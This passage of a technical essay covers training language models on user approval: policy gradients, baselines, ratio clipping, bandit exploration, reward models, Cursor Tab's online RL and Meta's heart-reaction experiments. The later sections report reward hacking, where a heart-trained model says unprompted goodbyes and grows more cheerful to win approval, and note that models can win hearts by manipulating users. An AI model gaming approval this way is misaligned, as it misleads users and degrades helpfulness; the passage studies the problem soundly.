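The weighted approvals add up to 670, so the estimated value is 0.67. This equals the candidate's true value, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) applies the same formula to whole translated sentences, each logged with one reward.

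To train a model, the developer changes its parameters in the direction that raises $\hat V$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, that direction is

$$\nabla\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The last factor is the change in parameters that makes the logged response more likely. The reward and the ratio determine how far the parameters move in that direction.

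If the model in training also wrote the responses, then $p_i=\pi(y_i\mid x_i)$ and every ratio is 1. The importance-weighted gradient then reduces to $r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the policy gradient, which Williams used in his 1992 REINFORCE algorithm. Most reinforcement learning on language models derives from this formula.

The cancellation has a side effect. Suppose each egg response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The expected push on the score of response $a$ is then

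$$\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current value, 0.48. "Six minutes" gets a push of 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, "twelve minutes" gets −0.056 and "it depends" gets 0.014. The best response rises slowly at first because the assistant rarely gives it. In the classification methods, dividing by the display probability made a rare response count as much as a common one. In the policy gradient each response counts according to how likely the model already is to say it, so an excellent response with a tiny probability may go unnoticed for a long time.

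### Baselines and offsets

As in Zadrozny's method, a disapproval with a reward of 0 contributes nothing. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward:

$$\big(r-b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities always add up to 1, so

$$\mathbf{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

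The baseline may depend on the context, but given the context it must be independent of the response.

A baseline of ½ gives an approval a weight of ½ and a disapproval a weight of −½. The Binary Offset algorithm uses the same magnitudes but handles a disapproval by switching the label to the other response. With two possible responses, A and B, a negative weight and a switched label have the same effect. Since $\pi(A)+\pi(B)=1$, $\nabla\pi(A)=-\nabla\pi(B)$, and any step that makes A less likely makes B more likely by the same amount.

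However, the offset improves a worst-case guarantee by lowering the mean weight, while the baseline reduces noise. Suppose 90% of users approve whatever the assistant tells them. Without a baseline, the average squared weight is 0.9, and each approval raises the probability of whichever response was shown. With a baseline of 0.9, the average squared weight is 0.09, so the developer needs a tenth as many verdicts to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

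This difference in purpose also explains why the best values differ. The best offset is the median reward, because the median minimises the average absolute distance from the rewards. Noise depends on squared distance, which the mean minimises, so the usual choice of baseline is the policy's average reward in that context. Strictly, the baseline with the least variance is

$$b^{*}=\frac{\mathbf{E}\big[r\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbf{E}\big[\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2\big]},$$

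which gives more weight to responses with large gradients. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* points out that these tend to be long responses and that length correlates with reward, so the plain average may be far from optimal for language models.

A baseline and an offset are no longer alike when there are more than two responses. Suppose a user dislikes "twelve minutes", and the baseline is ½. A gradient step on that verdict changes the three scores in these proportions: −0.40 for "twelve minutes", +0.05 for "six minutes" and +0.35 for "it depends". Most of the increase goes to "it depends" only because the assistant already says it most often.

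In free text, the alternatives include every other string the model could produce. A thumbs-down lowers the probability of the response shown and raises that of others, depending on the model's existing tendencies. Lawrence and colleagues warn that the probability may go to outputs worse than the one the user rejected, leaving a system worse than the old one. Further verdicts on the new outputs can correct the mistake, but only after users have seen those outputs.

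### One response instead of a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model attempts a mathematics problem four times and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so training reinforces the two correct attempts and suppresses the two wrong ones. GRPO also divides each score's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

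When a user reads only one response, the group contains one reward, which is also the group's average. The difference between the reward and the average is therefore always zero, and the model learns nothing. Even moderately sized groups give rough baselines. According to *Le Critique* (2026), if a prompt has success probability $q$ and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other $K-1$, the variance of that baseline is $q(1-q)/(K-1)$. At $q=0.5$, the standard error is 0.19 with eight responses and 0.13 with sixteen.

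Groups of attempts work well in mathematics and programming because a program can check any number of them. For conversation, a developer would need a substitute for the user. *UserRL* (2025) collects several attempts per query using simulated users, so the model is trained on simulated approval instead of real users' approval.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) needs only one response at each step because its baseline is a running success rate for each prompt. If a prompt's rate is 0.75, a success counts as +0.25 and a failure as −0.75. The method discounts old results faster when the model has changed more since its last attempt at that prompt. It uses the rate from before the new attempt, so the baseline is independent of the response. With Qwen3-8B, it outperformed GRPO by an average of 3.4 percentage points on five hard mathematics benchmarks.

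But the running rate requires returning to the same prompts many times, which is easy with a fixed set of mathematics problems and nearly impossible with conversations.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, instead set each prompt's baseline to a weighted average of the rewards on the other prompts in the same training batch. The weights depend on how difficult each prompt seems. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems under three update rules and compared four baselines. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. GPG is a simplified rule without importance ratios, and GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, whereas GRPO uses one per token.

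| Update rule | Eight responses, group average | One response, no baseline | One response, batch average | One response, BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 19.2% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| GPG | 49.2% | 22.7% | 46.3% | 48.3% |
| GSPO | 50.2% | 45.8% | 49.5% | 48.1% |

All the methods used 512 responses per training step, but BASIS ran for 150 steps and the others for 300. Training without a baseline was disastrous under two of the rules and lowered the score by about four points under the third.

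BASIS is hard to apply to user feedback because, before training starts, it generates a set of reference responses to every prompt and needs a verifier to score them, which no user will do. The batch average, which comes from an earlier method called REINFORCE++, needs only the verdicts themselves and recovered most of the loss in all three rows. But it treats every prompt as equally hard. When Gong and colleagues compared batches, its squared error nearly doubled as the spread of difficulty (the standard deviation of success rates) rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Conversations vary in difficulty at least as much, since the share of users pleased with a response ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the request.

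The developer can also predict the baseline. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates it from the model's internal states. To keep the gradient unbiased, it computes the baseline for one response from a second, independent response, so the developer must generate two. A separate network that predicts approval from the context alone would remove the need for a second response, but the developer would have to train that network as well.

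### When the ratios multiply

Fresh verdicts are hard to get when few users rate anything, so a developer would like to use each response for several updates. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) notes that the plain policy gradient uses each response for only one. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote the responses, so the ratios are no longer 1.

The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose the new model gives every token of a logged response a probability 2% higher than the old model did. Over 500 tokens, the ratio is

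$$1.02^{500}\approx 20{,}000.$$

If the new model is 20,000 times as likely as the old model to write a certain response, one approval of that response in a log of 1,000 verdicts adds 20 to the estimate, though the true value cannot exceed 1. The estimate is still unbiased, because the ratios of new to old probability average 1 over everything the old model might have written, with a few ratios of 20,000 balanced by many near 0. Most logs don't contain the rare response, so their estimates are too low, while the occasional log that does contain it gives an estimate that is far too high.

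The damage depends on whether the token differences are in the same direction. If each token's ratio is independently 1.02 or 0.98 with equal chance, most of the changes cancel. A standard approximation estimates how many fresh verdicts the old ones are worth by dividing their number by the average squared ratio for the whole response, which here is $1.0004^{500}\approx1.22$. A thousand verdicts are then worth about 820 fresh ones. With token ratios of 1.1 or 0.9, the average squared ratio is about 145, and a thousand verdicts are worth about seven fresh ones. Training tends to align the differences, because it raises the probability of a whole approved response and of others like it.

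Exact agreement is rare even when developers try to stay on-policy. Usually one program generates the responses and another trains the model. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* explains that numerical differences between the two programs can produce different probabilities from identical parameters. These small errors also multiply over a long response.

### Accepting some bias

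The simplest way to control the ratios is to limit them. Truncation replaces a ratio $w$ with $\min(w,C)$ for some cap $C$. Masking discards responses whose ratio lies outside a chosen range, and clipping moves such a ratio to the nearest end of the range.

All three reduce the influence of the responses that the new model favours most. In the egg example, a cap of 2 changes the ratio for "six minutes" from 5 to 2. The weighted approvals become 180 + 20 + 200 = 400, and the estimated value falls from 0.67 to 0.40. This is below the logging policy's value of 0.48, so the developer would reject a model that users would have preferred.

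Many methods use each token's own ratio instead of the product. These ratios stay close to 1, but they correct for less of the difference between the two models. The gradient is then that of a related objective in which the old model still writes everything before each token. This gradient is reliable only while the two models are close.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the best-known method of this kind, clips token ratios to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, once a token in an approved response has become 20% more likely than it was under the old model, that verdict no longer raises its probability. Clipping also keeps an update from moving the model too far. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* observes that developers choose the range before training begins, regardless of what the data turn out to be like.

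Limiting the ratios also makes the expected gradient depend on how verdicts are coded. With exact ratios, approval and disapproval can count as 1 and 0 or as 0 and −1 without changing it. Once the ratios are limited, the proof that a baseline averages out to zero no longer holds, and the two codings push the model in different directions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* removes this dependence by subtracting from each token's weighted gradient its average over all possible next tokens. The correction works with a single response per context because that average is a sum over a finite vocabulary, but it doesn't undo the underweighting.

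Self-normalised weights take a different approach. They divide by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of log entries:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

Suppose that by chance 120 users saw "six minutes", 190 saw "twelve minutes" and 690 saw "it depends", with the usual approval rates. The plain estimate is 0.76, because the heavily weighted response appeared too often. The ratios add up to about 1,089, and dividing by that sum instead of 1,000 gives 0.69, closer to the true 0.67. This second estimate cannot fall outside the range of the observed rewards. It is slightly biased in any finite log, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

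This works well for judging a fixed candidate, but it causes problems when a developer trains a model to maximise it. Lawrence and colleagues prove that both estimates reward useless solutions. A model can maximise the plain estimate by giving probability 1 to every logged output with a positive reward, including poor outputs with a reward just above zero. The self-normalised estimate reaches its maximum when every logged output below the top reward has probability 0 and at least one top-reward output has a probability above 0. With thumbs data, a model could get a perfect score by never repeating a disliked response, even if it almost never repeats a liked one and nearly all its output is text that nobody has judged.

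A doubly robust estimate fills that gap with a prediction $\hat r(x,y)$ of how users would judge each response, and uses the logged verdicts to correct the prediction:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_y\pi(y\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimate is unbiased if either the display probabilities or the predictions are right. The ratios now multiply only the prediction errors, so even large ratios have little effect on the estimate when the predictions are good.

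Even a crude predictor that gives 0.5 for every egg response reduces the bias from capping, because the cap then applies only to the predictor's errors. With exact ratios, the doubly robust estimate is 0.67, the correct value. With the cap of 2, it is 0.55, compared with 0.40 for the capped estimate without a predictor.

For free text, a developer can't compute the inner sum over all responses, but can approximate it by sampling responses from the new model and scoring them with the predictor. Where coverage is missing, the estimate relies on the predictions alone, with no verdicts to correct them.

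Lawrence and colleagues adapted a German–English translation system to transcripts of TED talks, using rewards simulated from reference translations. The original system scored 22.76 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference, and a system trained on the correct translations scored 25.58. Learning from randomly sampled, logged outputs with self-normalised weights improved the original score by 0.58 points. The doubly robust version, also with normalised weights, improved it by 2.04, so most of the gain came from predicting the quality of outputs that were not in the log. The models were linear, and they warn that normalising over the whole log would strain memory with neural networks.

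### How much to explore

A developer who controls what users see next can also improve the log by choosing how random the responses are. Epoch-Greedy, which Langford and Zhang published in 2008, makes a random choice, updates its best policy, follows that policy for a number of rounds and then repeats the cycle. The runs between random choices grow longer as evidence accumulates.

Its common descendant, ε-greedy, follows the best policy with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks any of the $K$ choices with equal chance. Every choice therefore has a display probability of at least $\epsilon/K$, which limits the ratios. The cost is that the learner keeps showing choices it already knows to be bad. Later algorithms try to explore more selectively:

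- Bagging trains several policies on random resamples of the data and picks a choice in proportion to their votes. It explores where the policies disagree.
- Online Cover trains a set of policies, each with a bonus for choices that the previous ones neglect. The bonus shrinks over time.
- RegCB computes a range of plausible losses for each choice and, in its optimistic version, picks the one whose best plausible loss is lowest.

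Bietti and colleagues compared these with a greedy learner that never explores on purpose. They counted the datasets on which one method was significantly better than another and subtracted those on which it was significantly worse. On 330 held-out datasets, RegCB led greedy by 7, a version of Cover without uniform exploration by 26, and ε-greedy by 68. Greedy led ε-greedy by 54. When they tuned every method separately on each dataset, the modified Cover did best under that coding of losses, though it had the most settings to tune.

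Bietti and colleagues explain greedy's strong performance by arguing that varied contexts lead even a greedy learner to try different choices. It can still fail badly when a good choice looks poor at the start. Uniform exploration hurt performance on most datasets, but it produced the most useful logs. To test whether each method's log could be used to evaluate any policy, they used it to estimate the value of a policy that chooses uniformly at random. The logs from ε-greedy gave good estimates, while those from greedy, RegCB and the modified Cover gave poor ones. A developer therefore has to weigh performance for current users against how useful the logs will be for later experiments.

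They also found that the best way to use the display probabilities was to train a predictor of the loss, weighting each example by $1/p$, and then pick the choice with the lowest predicted loss. With ε-greedy exploration, this method led the plain inverse-probability method by 133 datasets and the doubly robust method by 155. They suggest that regression is an easier problem for the learning algorithm than the weighted classification that the other two methods require.

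The numbers used to code verdicts also mattered. For the greedy learner, assigning a loss of 0 to a wrong choice and −1 to a right one was significantly better than assigning 1 and 0 on 136 datasets and worse on 42. Zero stays zero when divided by a small display probability, so it makes sense to assign it to the most common outcome, which early in training is a wrong choice. If users approve of most responses, the same reasoning favours a reward of 0 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and the median offset gives the same values.

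These rankings transfer only loosely to assistants. Of the 525 multiclass datasets in the comparison, 404 offered two choices and only 48 offered ten or more, and the policies were linear. Text chosen uniformly at random would be gibberish, so a language model has to explore by sampling from its own distribution, with the temperature controlling how often it produces less likely responses.

### Cursor Tab

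*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov, 2025) gives the clearest account of this approach in a commercial product. Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model guesses the programmer's next edit after each keystroke or cursor movement. The model displays the guess if it is confident enough, and the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. The account describes how the company trains the model on whether users accept its guesses. All the figures are the company's own.

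Cursor wanted its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, to interrupt users with fewer unwelcome suggestions. One solution was a filter. According to a researcher who examined its code, GitHub Copilot had one in 2022 that computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the model so that it would not produce the bad suggestions.

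Jain illustrates the reward with three numbers: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user would accept with probability $q$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,q-0.25\,(1-q)=q-0.25.$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion above that threshold and stays silent below it. Cursor subtracts the 0.25 only when the model shows a suggestion, which penalizes interruptions. A baseline would instead be subtracted from every outcome, including silence, and would leave the best policy unchanged. The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

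The model never has to output an acceptance probability. Jain presumes that it forms some internal estimate of whether $q$ exceeds 25%, but the training rewards only the decision whether to show a suggestion. Showing nothing is an unusually convenient alternative because its reward is known without asking anyone, so a rejected suggestion pushes the model towards showing nothing.

Cursor keeps the ratios close to 1 by training on responses from the current model, so the simple policy gradient is enough. After each update, the company deploys the new version, collects users' reactions to it and trains on those. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests arrive at the stated rate.

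The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain was that users saw fewer suggestions they did not want. The post doesn't give absolute acceptance rates, describe a randomised comparison between the two models, or measure whether the accepted code was better.

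Few chat services could use the method unchanged. Users react to almost everything Tab shows, and its edits are usually much shorter than chat responses. A chat service with a million messages a day and hearts on 0.1% of them, the rate at Meta, would collect about 80 hearts in two hours. It would have to reuse older verdicts, along with their ratios, or predict the verdicts users don't give.

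## Second view: predict approval first, then train on the prediction

A reward model predicts the verdicts that users don't give. Given a context $x$ and a response $y$, it outputs an estimate $\hat r(x,y)$ of the probability that the user would approve. The developer first fits the reward model to the logged verdicts. The current language model then writes new responses to real prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model to write more responses like those that score well.

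The best argument for training a reward model first is that it can score responses no user ever saw. Eighty hearts are too few to train a language model directly, but combined with hearts from earlier months, they can train a reward model that then scores millions of responses. The reward model can score several responses to the same prompt, which provides the group averages that GRPO needs. The current model writes those responses, so the developer has no large ratios to control and doesn't need to log display probabilities. The developer can also combine predicted approval with other rewards, such as one for safety, and can score a new model before anyone uses it.

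A developer who uses a reward model gives up the unbiased estimate that importance weighting provides. The model's predictions for new responses are accurate only if what it learned from the shown responses also holds for the new ones.

### Fitting a reward model to verdicts

The usual loss for a logged verdict $r$ is the log loss, also called binary cross-entropy:

$$-\,r\log\hat r(x,y)-(1-r)\log\big(1-\hat r(x,y)\big).$$

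The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true share of users who approve. In the earlier two-response example, the model would learn to predict 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, and a policy that picks the higher prediction would correctly choose B. Unlike the classifier trained on approvals alone, a reward model estimates approval rates rather than counts, so showing A nine times as often makes the estimate for A more precise but not higher.

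Verdicts still have a disadvantage compared with preference data, which hold the prompt fixed while the response varies. A thumbs-up may be due to an easy question, a cheerful user or something the assistant wrote five turns earlier. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this with Anthropic's Helpful dataset, in which annotators chose between two responses to the same prompt. They kept one response at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if the annotator had chosen it and 0 otherwise. A reward model trained on these single labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. However, the test was easier than learning from a real log, because each label still came from someone who had compared two responses to the same prompt.

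### The regression bound

Beygelzimer and Langford prove a bound on how much reward a policy can lose by picking the response with the highest prediction. Let $v(y)$ be the true average reward of response $y$ in some context. The squared-error regret of a predictor $\hat r$ is its mean squared error minus the lowest achievable, which equals the mean squared difference between $\hat r(y)$ and $v(y)$. In the proof, all $k$ responses have equal weight in that mean.

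Suppose the policy picks $a$ although $a^*$ is better by $\Delta=v(a^*)-v(a)$. It does so only if $\hat r(a)\ge\hat r(a^*)$, so the errors on the two responses must add up to at least $\Delta$. Squared error is smallest when the two share the mistake equally, with both predictions at the midpoint and each off by $\Delta/2$. The other $k-2$ predictions can be perfect. Therefore

$$\mathrm{reg}_{\text{sq}}\;\ge\;\frac1k\cdot 2\left(\frac{\Delta}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\Delta^2}{2k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\sqrt{2k\,\mathrm{reg}_{\text{sq}}}.$$

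The inequality still holds after averaging over contexts, because the average of a set of numbers never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. It is also tight, since a predictor can make exactly these errors.

In the A/B case, a model that predicts 0.7 for both responses is off by 0.1 on each, so its regression regret, measured in squared error, is 0.01. The policy may then choose A and lose 0.2, which is exactly the bound's limit, $\sqrt{2\times2\times0.01}$. Because of the square root, cutting the regression regret a hundredfold, to 0.0001, lowers the limit only tenfold, to 0.02. With 50 responses, a regression regret of 0.01 allows a policy regret of 1, the largest possible. With Binary Offset, by contrast, a classification regret of 0.01 limits the policy regret to 0.01.

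The comparison makes regression look slightly worse than it is, because a squared error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 0.1 in the approval rate. The bound is linear in the typical (root-mean-square) error, and with two responses the policy loses at most twice that error.

Real logs don't give every response equal weight, however. If the log shows the two responses with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_{a^*}$, the same minimisation gives

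$$\Delta\le\sqrt{\left(\frac1{p_a}+\frac1{p_{a^*}}\right)\mathrm{reg}_{\text{sq}}}.$$

When 90% of users see A, a model that predicts 0.62 for both responses has a squared-error regret of only 0.0036 on the log. It looks better than the model that predicted 0.7 because nearly all of its error falls on B, which few users saw, but it can make the same mistake.

In Beygelzimer and Langford's experiments, a single regressor for all choices usually did worse than a separate one for each. On the dataset of 25 letters, one type of regression tree had an error rate of 69.7% as a single regressor and 44.6% as 25 separate ones. A reward model for text has to be a single regressor, but it takes the response's text as input, while the single regressors in those experiments received only a label for each choice. The reward model can therefore apply what it learned from one response to similar ones.

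### When regression is a sound basis

The bound does not establish whether a learner can make its squared error small. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) show in *Beyond UCB* that regression is enough for near-optimal learning under one condition, called realizability. The regression algorithm searches a class of functions, such as linear models or neural networks of a given size, and realizability means that this class contains the true average reward $f^*(x,y)=\mathbf{E}[r(y)\mid x]$.

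Their algorithm, SquareCB, works in rounds. It predicts the reward of each of the $K$ responses and finds the one with the highest prediction, $b$. It shows every other response with probability

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma\,\big(\hat r(b)-\hat r(y)\big)},$$

and $b$ gets the remaining probability. (Foster and Rakhlin state the rule for losses.) After the user responds, the algorithm updates its predictor with the new verdict. The number $\gamma$ controls how strongly it favours the leader. If it predicts the right approval rates for the egg question, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, then $\gamma=10$ gives "six minutes" a probability of 0.76, "twelve minutes" 0.10 and "it depends" 0.14. With $\gamma=100$, "six minutes" gets 0.96.

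The rule ensures that a costly mistake shows up as a prediction error on responses that users actually see. In every round,

$$\text{expected regret}\;\le\;\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathbf{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-f^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big].$$

Adding up $T$ rounds and choosing $\gamma$ well gives, with high probability, a total regret of at most

$$4\sqrt{K\,T\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{sq}}(T)}$$

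plus a term of order $\sqrt{KT}$ that allows for bad luck. Here $\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{sq}}(T)$ is the total squared-error regret over all rounds. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret of $4\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{sq}}(T)/T}$, so the square root and the number of choices are both still there. The improvement lies in the quantity under the root. For many realizable problems, $\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{sq}}(T)$ grows only like the logarithm of $T$. If it is 100 after a million rounds with ten responses, the main term allows an average regret of 0.13, and if it were still 100 after a hundred million rounds, 0.013. Without further assumptions no algorithm can beat the $\sqrt{KT}$ growth, so the root is not a defect of regression.

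Foster and Rakhlin note that log loss also works in place of squared error, which covers reward models trained on verdicts. They also show that if realizability fails and the best function in the class is off by up to $\varepsilon$, the average regret rises by at most $5\varepsilon\sqrt K$. With four responses and an error of 0.01, the increase is at most 0.1, and more data won't remove it.

SquareCB needs a predictor that stays accurate after every update, on responses that the algorithm chooses. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) relax this requirement in *Bypassing the Monster* for contexts drawn independently from one distribution. Their algorithm achieves the optimal rate with ordinary regression on stored data, and the number of refits grows only with the logarithm of $T$. A schedule that doubles the interval each time would refit about 20 times in a million rounds. They also point out that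 RegCB, which did well in the comparison by Bietti and colleagues, can have regret that grows almost in proportion to $T$ in the worst case.

Both guarantees depend on collecting fresh verdicts on the responses the current predictor rates highly. Neither applies when a developer fits a reward model once to an old log and then optimises against it for thousands of steps, even if realizability holds.

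### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues chose hearts after comparing them with thumbs. They tested which first-day reactions by new Meta AI users were associated with still being active 8 to 14 days later. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already enjoy the assistant may both leave hearts and come back.

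To leave a heart, a user has to hold a finger on the message and pick the emoji. Han and colleagues labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, though the lack of a heart doesn't mean the user disapproved. They trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters as a reward model, called P[Love], using the log loss on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation.

At the natural rate of about 0.1%, a million examples would contain only about a thousand hearts, so they raised the share of hearts to 10%. That changes what the predictions mean. If selection depends only on the label, it multiplies the odds of a heart by the same constant for every message. Writing $q$ for the true probability and $q'$ for the probability in the resampled data,

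$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=c\,\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad c=\frac{0.1/0.9}{0.001/0.999}\approx111.$$

A response with a true probability of 0.1% gets a score of 10%, one with 0.2% gets 18%, and one with 1% gets 53%. These scores are far too high as probabilities, but they rank the responses in the same order. A model too small to fit the data well may still fit it differently after resampling. Dividing the predicted odds by 111 recovers the original scale.

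Averages of the raw scores are less reliable than rankings. Suppose every response from one assistant has a 0.4% chance of a heart, while half of another assistant's responses have a 0.1% chance and the other half have a 0.9% chance. The second assistant earns more hearts, 0.5% on average, but its mean score is lower, at 0.301 compared with 0.308.

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUROC of 0.85. This is the probability that a random message with a heart scores higher than a random message without one, and it doesn't depend on the share of messages with hearts. A high AUROC doesn't mean the model can tell good responses from bad ones. Hearts are more common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often come at the end of a chat. A model that used only the topic could therefore score well above 0.5, but it couldn't help choose between two responses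 to the same prompt.

A second test avoids this problem by fixing the prompts. Han and colleagues had ten successive versions of the assistant, none trained for hearts, respond to the same 10,000 prompts, and computed each version's mean P[Love] score. The correlation between this score and the change in the live heart rate was 0.95. With ten versions, the standard 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. They conclude that the score can help decide which versions to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They warn that slower signals, such as whether users stay, are harder to predict.

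### Three policies

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All used a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both from models trained on expert comparisons. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the language model wrote four responses to a prompt, the relevant reward model picked the best, and training made that response more likely. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, discouraged large changes from the starting model. Users in the live test were randomly assigned one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

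| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses with "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are relative to a low base of about 1,000 hearts per million messages, which rose to about 1,097 or 1,280. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the larger from 18.7% to 37.4%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true intervals are probably wider. With wider intervals, the smaller gain might not be distinguishable from zero, but the larger one almost certainly would be.

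Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16% at the two weights. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both, while false refusals fell slightly. A reward model produced the helpfulness figures, so they don't measure how much worse users found the answers.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Responses stayed about the same length, but both Love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores. Filtering such examples from its training data barely helped.

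The model with the highest Love weight also learned to sign off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. In one example, the user types gibberish several times and the model says goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploits a feature that raises its reward without making the response better. They trace it to the training data, where a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, which is also when the assistant says goodbye. P[Love] learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, but it could not learn from those examples that an unprompted goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant.

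But the goodbyes probably contributed little to the 28%. The model with weight 0.3 wrote about 20,800 more responses with "bye" per million than the baseline. If each still had twice the usual chance of a heart, that would add about 21 hearts, out of a total gain of 280. P[Love] also predicted its target reasonably well. Its mean score rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the intervals for the live gains. Most of the extra hearts were real and came from something other than goodbyes, presumably the warmer tone. A developer may still not want them, since a model can also win hearts by manipulating users.

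### Why accuracy on logged responses is not enough

A reward model is trained to be accurate on the kind of response that the log contains. Optimisation then searches for the responses with the highest scores. Some of these are excellent, but the model overrates others, and a harder search finds more of the overrated ones.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make this precise. They measure the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ of a reward model on responses from a base policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the coverage of a new policy by

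$$C^\pi=\mathbf{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C^\pi$ is the average factor by which the new policy has raised the probability of the responses it now gives. A high value means poor coverage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$.

A reward model could be perfect except on one response in 10,000, which every user would dislike but which gets the top score. Its mean squared error would be 0.0001, so it would look very good on any ordinary test set. A policy that always gives the flawed response has $C^\pi=10{,}000$, and the bound on the error is 1, which equals the reward model's actual error on that response. Best-of-four selection picks the flawed response on about one prompt in 2,500, while best-of-10,000 selection picks it on 63% of prompts. For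 best-of-$N$ selection in general, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss from such errors can grow like $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. In the worst case, any method that relies on the same reward model loses at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ compared with a good policy whose coverage value is at most $C$, for any $C$ of 16 or more.

A single choice of the best of four responses, as in Meta's training, looks mild by this measure, but the changes could accumulate because training repeated the choice for around 10,000 steps, each starting from the model that earlier steps had already changed. Only the KL penalty and the other rewards limited how far the model moved.

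*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the effect using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model's outputs for the smaller models' scores. With more optimisation, the gold score first rose and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-$N$ selection.

More data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. The achievable gain then grows like

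$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

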